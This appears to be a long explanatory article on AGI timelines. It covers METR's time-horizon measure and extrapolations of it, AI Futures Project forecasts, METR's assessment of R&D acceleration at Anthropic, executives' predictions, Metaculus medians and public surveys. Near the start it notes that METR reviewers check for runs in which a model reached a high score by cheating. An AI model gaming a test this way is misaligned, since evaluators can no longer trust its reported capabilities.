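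1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times, with tools for working on a computer. Reviewers check for runs in which the model got a high score by cheating.
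3. Analysts fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply performance falls. For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a k of 1, it gives:

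| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. An employer who wanted it to succeed four times out of five would therefore have to give it much shorter jobs than one who accepted a 50% success rate.

A four-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

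The human times also come from people who are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who already knew the project might finish much sooner. A long task is something like repairing a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a company could give them to a thousand people.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that on the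 new tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Extending the trend to a month or a year of work

With these two numbers, anyone can calculate when the horizon would reach a given length:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or about 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 to 2,000 hours is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. The table also shows a slower doubling time of 7 months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

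| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months: late summer 2027 | 18 months: mid-2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months: autumn 2028 | 43 months: mid-2030 |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider long timelines once AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks. At the faster rate, the 50% horizon would pass two 40-hour work weeks in under six months.

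The arithmetic assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but so far it has been getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. It is now 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including METR's, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

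That explanation gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training rewards the ones that work. Spending on this could grow very quickly while it was a small share of the total budget, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, made this argument when the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown yet, though one could still come in 2027.

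It is also uncertain how long the longest tasks take people. In a January update to its tests, METR (2026) said it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

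The doubling time is the more important of the two for forecasts. If today's true horizon is 27 hours divided by 2.3, or about 12 hours, the dates in the table become 1.2 doublings later, which is only about four months at the faster rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time. Those people would finish faster than a typical professional, so the horizons of the newest models would come out too low.

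The calculation also treats every doubling as an equal step. The statistician William Fithian checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes turned out to be nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, so some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. This matters less for recent growth, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside the 2-to-30-minute range. Neither result shows whether the pattern continues to tasks that take a year.

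### Whether success on tests carries over to real work

Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not give a date for AGI, because a model with a one-year horizon on software tasks could still be bad at managing a project or teaching a class. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found that models do worse when the work is messy or when people judge the result as a whole. It also found similar exponential growth in other domains, from different starting points.

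Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results are evidence that models lag on such work, but not that their progress has stopped.

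The size of the lag is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated that the METR trend implied a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed for a comparable model, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the whole frontier on September 1, 2026, Naam found that the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

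Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than from METR's tests. His estimate looks too high, because METR's own figure for public models in November was up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is a quarter as long, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon would be just under 7 hours, which is still more than thirty times the 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

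If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, AI performance on real work would trail performance on the tests by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay would keep growing too.

One reply to Naam is that some real tasks may be impossible. If a sixth of a company's requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 96% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This would make an 80% horizon look very short even for an excellent model. Test designers remove impossible tasks, so METR's figures do not have this problem.

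Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap. It puts the 50% success horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a third to a half of METR's figure, and finds no sign that the difference is growing quickly. On programming tasks whose results are easy to check, it puts the horizon at about 20 times METR's figure. The same model could therefore have a horizon of several hours on a company's ordinary work and several weeks on a programming job with good automatic tests.

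### How AI could shorten its own timeline

Extending a trend also leaves out a possible feedback loop. AI models already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If they help researchers build a better model sooner, that model can help even more with the next one.

Suppose a milestone is 30 months away at the historical rate of progress. If AI doubles that rate and the rate then stays constant, the milestone is 15 months away. If the rate instead starts at double and doubles again every nine months, the milestone is only about 10 months away. A forecaster who expects AI to keep speeding up its own progress can therefore give a much earlier date than one who doesn't, based on the same evidence.

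Researchers who write code twice as fast do not make progress twice as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. They also have to choose the right experiments, a skill called research taste. Forecasters who model the feedback loop therefore have to estimate how quickly AI improves at both coding and research taste, and how much extra progress this produces from the same chips.

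The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the best-known forecasts of this kind. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. At the time, most of them thought the single most likely year was 2027 or 2028, but they also saw a substantial chance that it would take much longer.

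The project has since revised its dates in both directions, using three milestones that are easy to confuse:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The project says this would automate all white-collar work.

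| Forecast made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation to superintelligence, in the AI 2027 scenario | During 2027 |
| December 2025 | AC, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AC, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR, Kokotajlo's forecast | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR, all the authors | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI, range across the authors | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

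The December 2025 model used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, estimated the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) required to reach it, and then simulated how AI's help with research would speed up the growth of effective compute. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that AI progress at that point was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario.

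Three months later the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had longer time horizons than expected. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because of Claude Opus 4.6's performance. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, and it was based on a judgement about what coding requires rather than on a trend.

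*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed strongly about whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increased, and this assumption alone could change the forecast date greatly.

They therefore added forecasts that use AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Coding uplift became their preferred method. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no speedup, so the method subtracts 1 and extrapolates the growth of the remainder. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 8.5. The remainder has to grow from 0.5 to 7.5, which takes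 3.9 doublings, or just under two years. This avoids choosing a time horizon, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder. The August forecasts gave only slightly earlier dates than the previous ones.

### Why forecasts moved again in November 2026

The next revision, on November 10, was much larger, mainly because of an investigation of Anthropic by METR. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

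METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

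From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Assigning AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar number, since 2⁰·⁸ is about 1.74. The estimated speed-up was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026.

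The authors then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do continue their trend | Late 2027 |
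| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the index brings a growing gain in research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improves its own software very quickly without needing more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| The full AI Futures model | Only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up count | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the December date is based on the staff estimates of past speed-ups, while the July date comes from assuming that all the speed-up has come in the last twelve months.

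Extending trends in research taste, labor uplift or automation levels could easily give dates that are too late, because it leaves out the further acceleration that automation would bring. But the labor figures are self-reported, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can drive an explosive increase in AI's abilities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

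The six results are close together, but they are not independent. Several use Anthropic's figures, and the last two rows of the table depend on assumptions about how AI research feeds back into itself. If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic less than METR thinks, several of the dates would be later.

The overall speed-up might be smaller than the forecast assumes. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Estimates based on Anthropic's own scores range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. If AI still accounts for 80% of the effect, an overall speed-up of 1.4 implies an AI contribution of only about 1.3, compared with 1.7 in the forecast.

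The scores can also be interpreted in more than one way. dprkay (2026) argued in *dprkay's Shortform* that they fit a one-time jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting acceleration, but notes that unreleased models continued the faster trend. dprkay's interpretation is within METR's range and still implies considerable acceleration, though it would make the current pace a less dramatic break from the past.

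Faster spending on computing power does not seem to explain the change. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident of this, though it thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR's finding about them, which matters most for the feedback loop.

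The February 2027 result needs particular caution because it comes from running the existing model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Such a speed-up had a very low probability in the model, so in most of these futures other things also happened unusually fast. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Adding the requirement that AI's speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May moved the predicted date later.

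A result to which a model gave almost no probability may also mean that the model is wrong. The authors looked for the error by considering different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

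## What dates do AI company leaders and prediction markets give?

Leaders of AI companies usually give their dates in interviews and, unlike the AI Futures Project, publish no calculation to support them. Readers can still check who spoke, when, and what kind of AI they predicted. Where a leader gave a number of years instead of a date, the table adds the calendar dates in brackets.

| Speaker | When | What would exist | Expected date |
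|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Two or three years (2025 or 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years (January 2027 to January 2028) |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
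| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Very likely within five years (by April 2031) |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 or sooner |
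| Demis Hassabis | June 2026 | AGI | Three to five years (mid-2029 to mid-2031) |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 |

The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 traces Hassabis's April, June and October estimates in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The May estimate comes from an Axios interview summarized in *AGI could be here in three years, says DeepMind CEO* (2026). Part of the change since June is due to the passing of time, which by October would have shortened a window of three to five years to between two years eight months and four years eight months. Hassabis instead gave two to three years, which moved the near end a further eight months closer and the far end a further twenty. Kanchwala notes that other outlets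 quote longer windows from his appearances at Davos and in India early in the year, so it is unclear how far his estimate moved over 2026 as a whole.

澎湃新闻 links the October revision partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Hassabis also heads. That progress is weak evidence for AGI as he defines it, because a system that finds drugs may be able to do little else. In the Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis predicted that people will look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of extremely rapid change driven by AI.

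Legg may have brought his deadline forward by a year as well as raising the probability, because "by 2028" may include 2028 itself, while "before 2028" does not. Digg reported the newer estimate on November 25 and described the 65% as provisional. The Decoder reported that Legg puts three to six years between Minimal AGI and Full AGI, so if Minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's definition is close to Full AGI, so he expects the harder milestone at least a year sooner than Legg's figures imply.

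Amodei has also changed both his dates and his standard. His 2023 remark, quoted by a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, was about how a model would come across in conversation. By March 2025, Anthropic was telling the White House to expect AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic the only AI company its author knows of with an official AGI timeline, and is skeptical of the date, which is now months away.

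Altman's target, reported by TechCrunch, is much narrower than AGI. It resembles the Superhuman AI Researcher, though "legitimate" is a vague standard. Musk didn't specify a test for "smarter than any human" either. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's prediction as missed.

### Commentators and independent forecasters

On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. One major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

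Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil is among the forecasters who expect slower progress, but still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The 2040 date is for machines taking over all work, which could happen long after they surpass experts.

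According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for signs of global catastrophe, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### How Metaculus turns forecasts into a date

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. For a question about a date, each person enters a probability distribution over possible dates. The site combines these distributions, giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median of the result. A scoring system rewards accurate forecasts, but it gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate on a question that could stay open for decades.

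Two users wrote the site's main questions about AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier standard, and Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the harder one. Each question requires a single system that can explain what it is doing and meets all four conditions in its column:

| Area | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
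|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
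| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, within 100 hours of play | Follow written instructions to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

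Some of these conditions are now outdated. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from 2023, argues that the prize's test is the hardest of the four weakly general conditions because it is the only one in which people try to expose the machine. The limit of nine SAT exams is also hard to meet, since a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. The date for weakly general AI therefore depends partly on whether someone builds a suitable system and runs the tests.

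80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder question's definition of AGI is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so AI might do most remote jobs before it could build the model car. But it does not require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could also meet the definition while being useless for most remote jobs.

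### How the Metaculus dates moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early medians for both questions, except the 2020 median for general AI, which comes from 80,000 Hours. A dash means there is no figure for that date.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 | The Decoder, 80,000 Hours |
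| Around spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Around spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 | Metaculus |
| September 5, 2025 | April 16, 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 13, 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
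| Between late July and late October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |
| After November 10, 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 | Metaculus |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when both medians moved earlier by more than 16 years. AI Impacts found that researchers' forecasts also moved earlier over roughly the same period.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Between September 5 and October 30, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved six months later. The median for general AI moved three and a half years later between February and mid-October, though some of that change may have come before GPT-5.

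An analysis ryan_greenblatt wrote two weeks after GPT-5's release helps explain why the model could make people expect AGI later. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant models with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and the much larger training runs had not produced a big jump.

The forecasters then reversed direction, and by late 2026 their median date for general AI was within two weeks of where it had been in February 2025. In between, it had moved more than three years later. The expected wait still shortened from just over five years to under three and a half, because the date ended up almost unchanged while time passed.

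The middle half of the distribution narrowed too. In February 2025, the forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 10, 2026, which has now passed, and a 75% chance of arriving by April 2038. By the second half of 2026, those dates had moved to March 2028 and October 2036. In spring 2023, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by January 2026. That date has also passed, and the forecasting question is still open.

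Forecasts on another Metaculus question suggest that the date for general AI is later because of robotics or some other quirk of the definition. In the second half of 2026, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI at the time. The comparison is rough, since only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, and adding a median gap to a median date doesn't necessarily give the median date for superintelligence. But if forecasters expect superintelligence before a machine that meets Barnett's conditions, those conditions are a poor guide to when AI will match people at intellectual work.

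Prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the outcome, have been less informative. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Barnett's criteria and shows an expected date of 2036, but it has only 23 traders. The expected date is also a mean, so a few forecasts of dates late in the century pull it well past the median.

Traders on Kalshi in January 2026 gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and traders on Polymarket gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2027, according to TechBullion. How such contracts resolve depends heavily on who decides that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's president, for example, was welcoming reporters to the "AGI era" eight months after the Kalshi estimate.

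### Do company leaders have a reason to name early dates?

AI company leaders have a financial incentive to give early dates, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money more easily and justify enormous spending on chips. 80,000 Hours adds that these leaders are a self-selected group of optimists. Its review still gives their views some weight, because they see the next generation of models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress. Todd found that their forecasts over the past 18 months had been only a little too optimistic.

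Those who reject the charge of hype usually reply that forecasts from outside the companies have also moved earlier. Besides Metaculus, they can point to Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting team with an excellent record on current events. In 2022 the team gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. After its January 2023 update, it gave about 28% by 2030, nearly the same probability twelve years sooner. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears across surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power, though they warn that all these methods have serious limitations.

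This agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters were independent, but many of them are closely connected. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, also works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The Metaculus page for general AI lists that project's November update among factors that could change the date, so some Metaculus forecasters have presumably read it. Samotsvety warns that members with a particular interest in AI may have been more likely to join the exercise.

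*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a harsher version of this criticism. It describes the people who keep predicting AGI soon as an insular subculture, "saying increasingly small numbers to each other". The connections between forecasters support part of that charge. But in 2025 the Metaculus forecasters' median date moved later by more than three years, so they seem to respond to disappointing evidence as well as to exciting evidence.

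Commercial interest also doesn't reliably predict who gives the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project and Sentinel don't sell AI models, yet the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and Sentinel's date for superhuman AI is at least as early as Hassabis's date for AGI. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI developers, but he gives one of the later dates.

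Company interests can still affect outside forecasts through the evidence companies choose to release. The AI Futures Project's November revision, for example, relied mainly on METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic.

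## What does the public expect?

Members of the public have said that human-level AI is two years away, decades away or never coming, depending on the question they were asked. Most of them haven't invested in an AI company or built a career around the dangers of AI, so they lack some of the motives that might bias company leaders and professional forecasters. But many have never had a reason to think about when AGI will arrive.

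### Dates from two years to never

The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents estimated the chance that machines would do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Averaged using AI Impacts' method, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2026. The same method had given 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

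Part of this gap could come from the survey's definition, which is easier to meet than AI Impacts' version of HLMI. The center doubted that this explained much, partly because a 2017 pilot survey had produced similar answers. But the pilot's definition, AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", was no stricter than the survey's, so it couldn't show whether a stricter one would change the answers. Toby Walsh provides better evidence because he questioned both groups in one study. The median AI expert gave 2061, and the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039.

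Americans gave even shorter timelines in the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs with nationally representative samples. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 1,099 adults surveyed between May and July 2023. The questions began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that...?", and people could give a number, "already happened" or "never". Among those who didn't answer "never", the median was two years for the first AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

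These answers make little sense as a forecast, because most researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing and expect superintelligence later. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* explains that the survey left the three terms undefined to get a baseline for how people understood them. Some respondents may have taken "AGI" to mean something like ChatGPT, which was then about six months old.

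Swedes looked far more skeptical a year later. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled adults took part between June and October 2024. Asked whether AI would one day give rise to machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans", about 72% said it would not, and only 13% expected such machines within ten years.

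The headline result of such a survey can depend on how analysts treat people who answer "never". Among the 28% of Swedes who expected these machines, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or 2035 to 2039. If the researchers had excluded the "nevers", as the AIMS medians do, they could have reported that Swedes expect human-level AI in the late 2030s.

The wording probably also pushed the Swedes towards "never". The question asked about jobs, and AI researchers give much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect a similar effect here. More of their respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%). Such superintelligent machines should be able to do most jobs, so many people probably didn't treat the two questions as parts of one forecast.

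### Why the answers are unstable

People who have never considered when AGI will arrive have to make up an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question strongly influences what they say. Two American polls from the autumn of 2025 gave nearly opposite results. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that ended on October 5, 67% thought that somebody would develop "superhuman AI", meaning AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Later that month, YouGov showed 1,770 adults the statement "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence." According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 61% called it somewhat or very likely. If both results hold for the whole population, at least 28% of Americans expect superhuman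 AI and also think AI will probably never surpass us.

The wording of the questions could bias answers in different directions. Bryson Gillette had told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months. YouGov's statement starts with a claim almost everyone accepts, that AI will keep improving, which may lead people to agree with the rest.

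People may also separate "human intelligence" from the intelligence of any particular human. In 2026, YouGov asked respondents how AI's thinking ability compares with their own and with that of various public figures (*Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*). The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 options whom more people rated above AI than below it, so respondents did not, on balance, rate their own thinking above AI's.

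Surveys that don't offer "not sure" as an answer hide a lot of this uncertainty. Another AIMS survey, in spring 2023, asked when AI would be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering. Respondents could give a number of years or answer "already" or "never", and 10% said never. When the same survey asked whether AI could ever be sentient and allowed "not sure", 24% said it never could and 38% weren't sure.

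Questions about probability have a similar weakness, because people with no idea may answer 50%. If everyone did this when asked about the next ten years, the pooled forecast would put AGI ten years away. The same answer to a question about the next 20 years would put it 20 years away. The median American's answer of 54% for 2028 is close enough to 50% to raise the suspicion that people were guessing in this way.

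Such answers are more useful for comparing groups or years, as long as the wording stays the same. Bryson Gillette quizzed people on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 86% thought somebody would develop AI that performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, compared with 59% of the lowest scorers. In Public First's polling, 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier. The answers can also help predict political behavior, whether or not the dates are accurate. The Sentience Institute argues that if people expect AGI within five years, politicians should expect more support for AI legislation in the near future.

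### A more concrete question

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked members of the US public, experts and superforecasters about METR's time horizon, which is less vague than "AGI". All three groups predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours, and the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from these two answers, counting to the middle of the year given.

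| Group | Longest horizon by end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Just under 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | More than 7 years |

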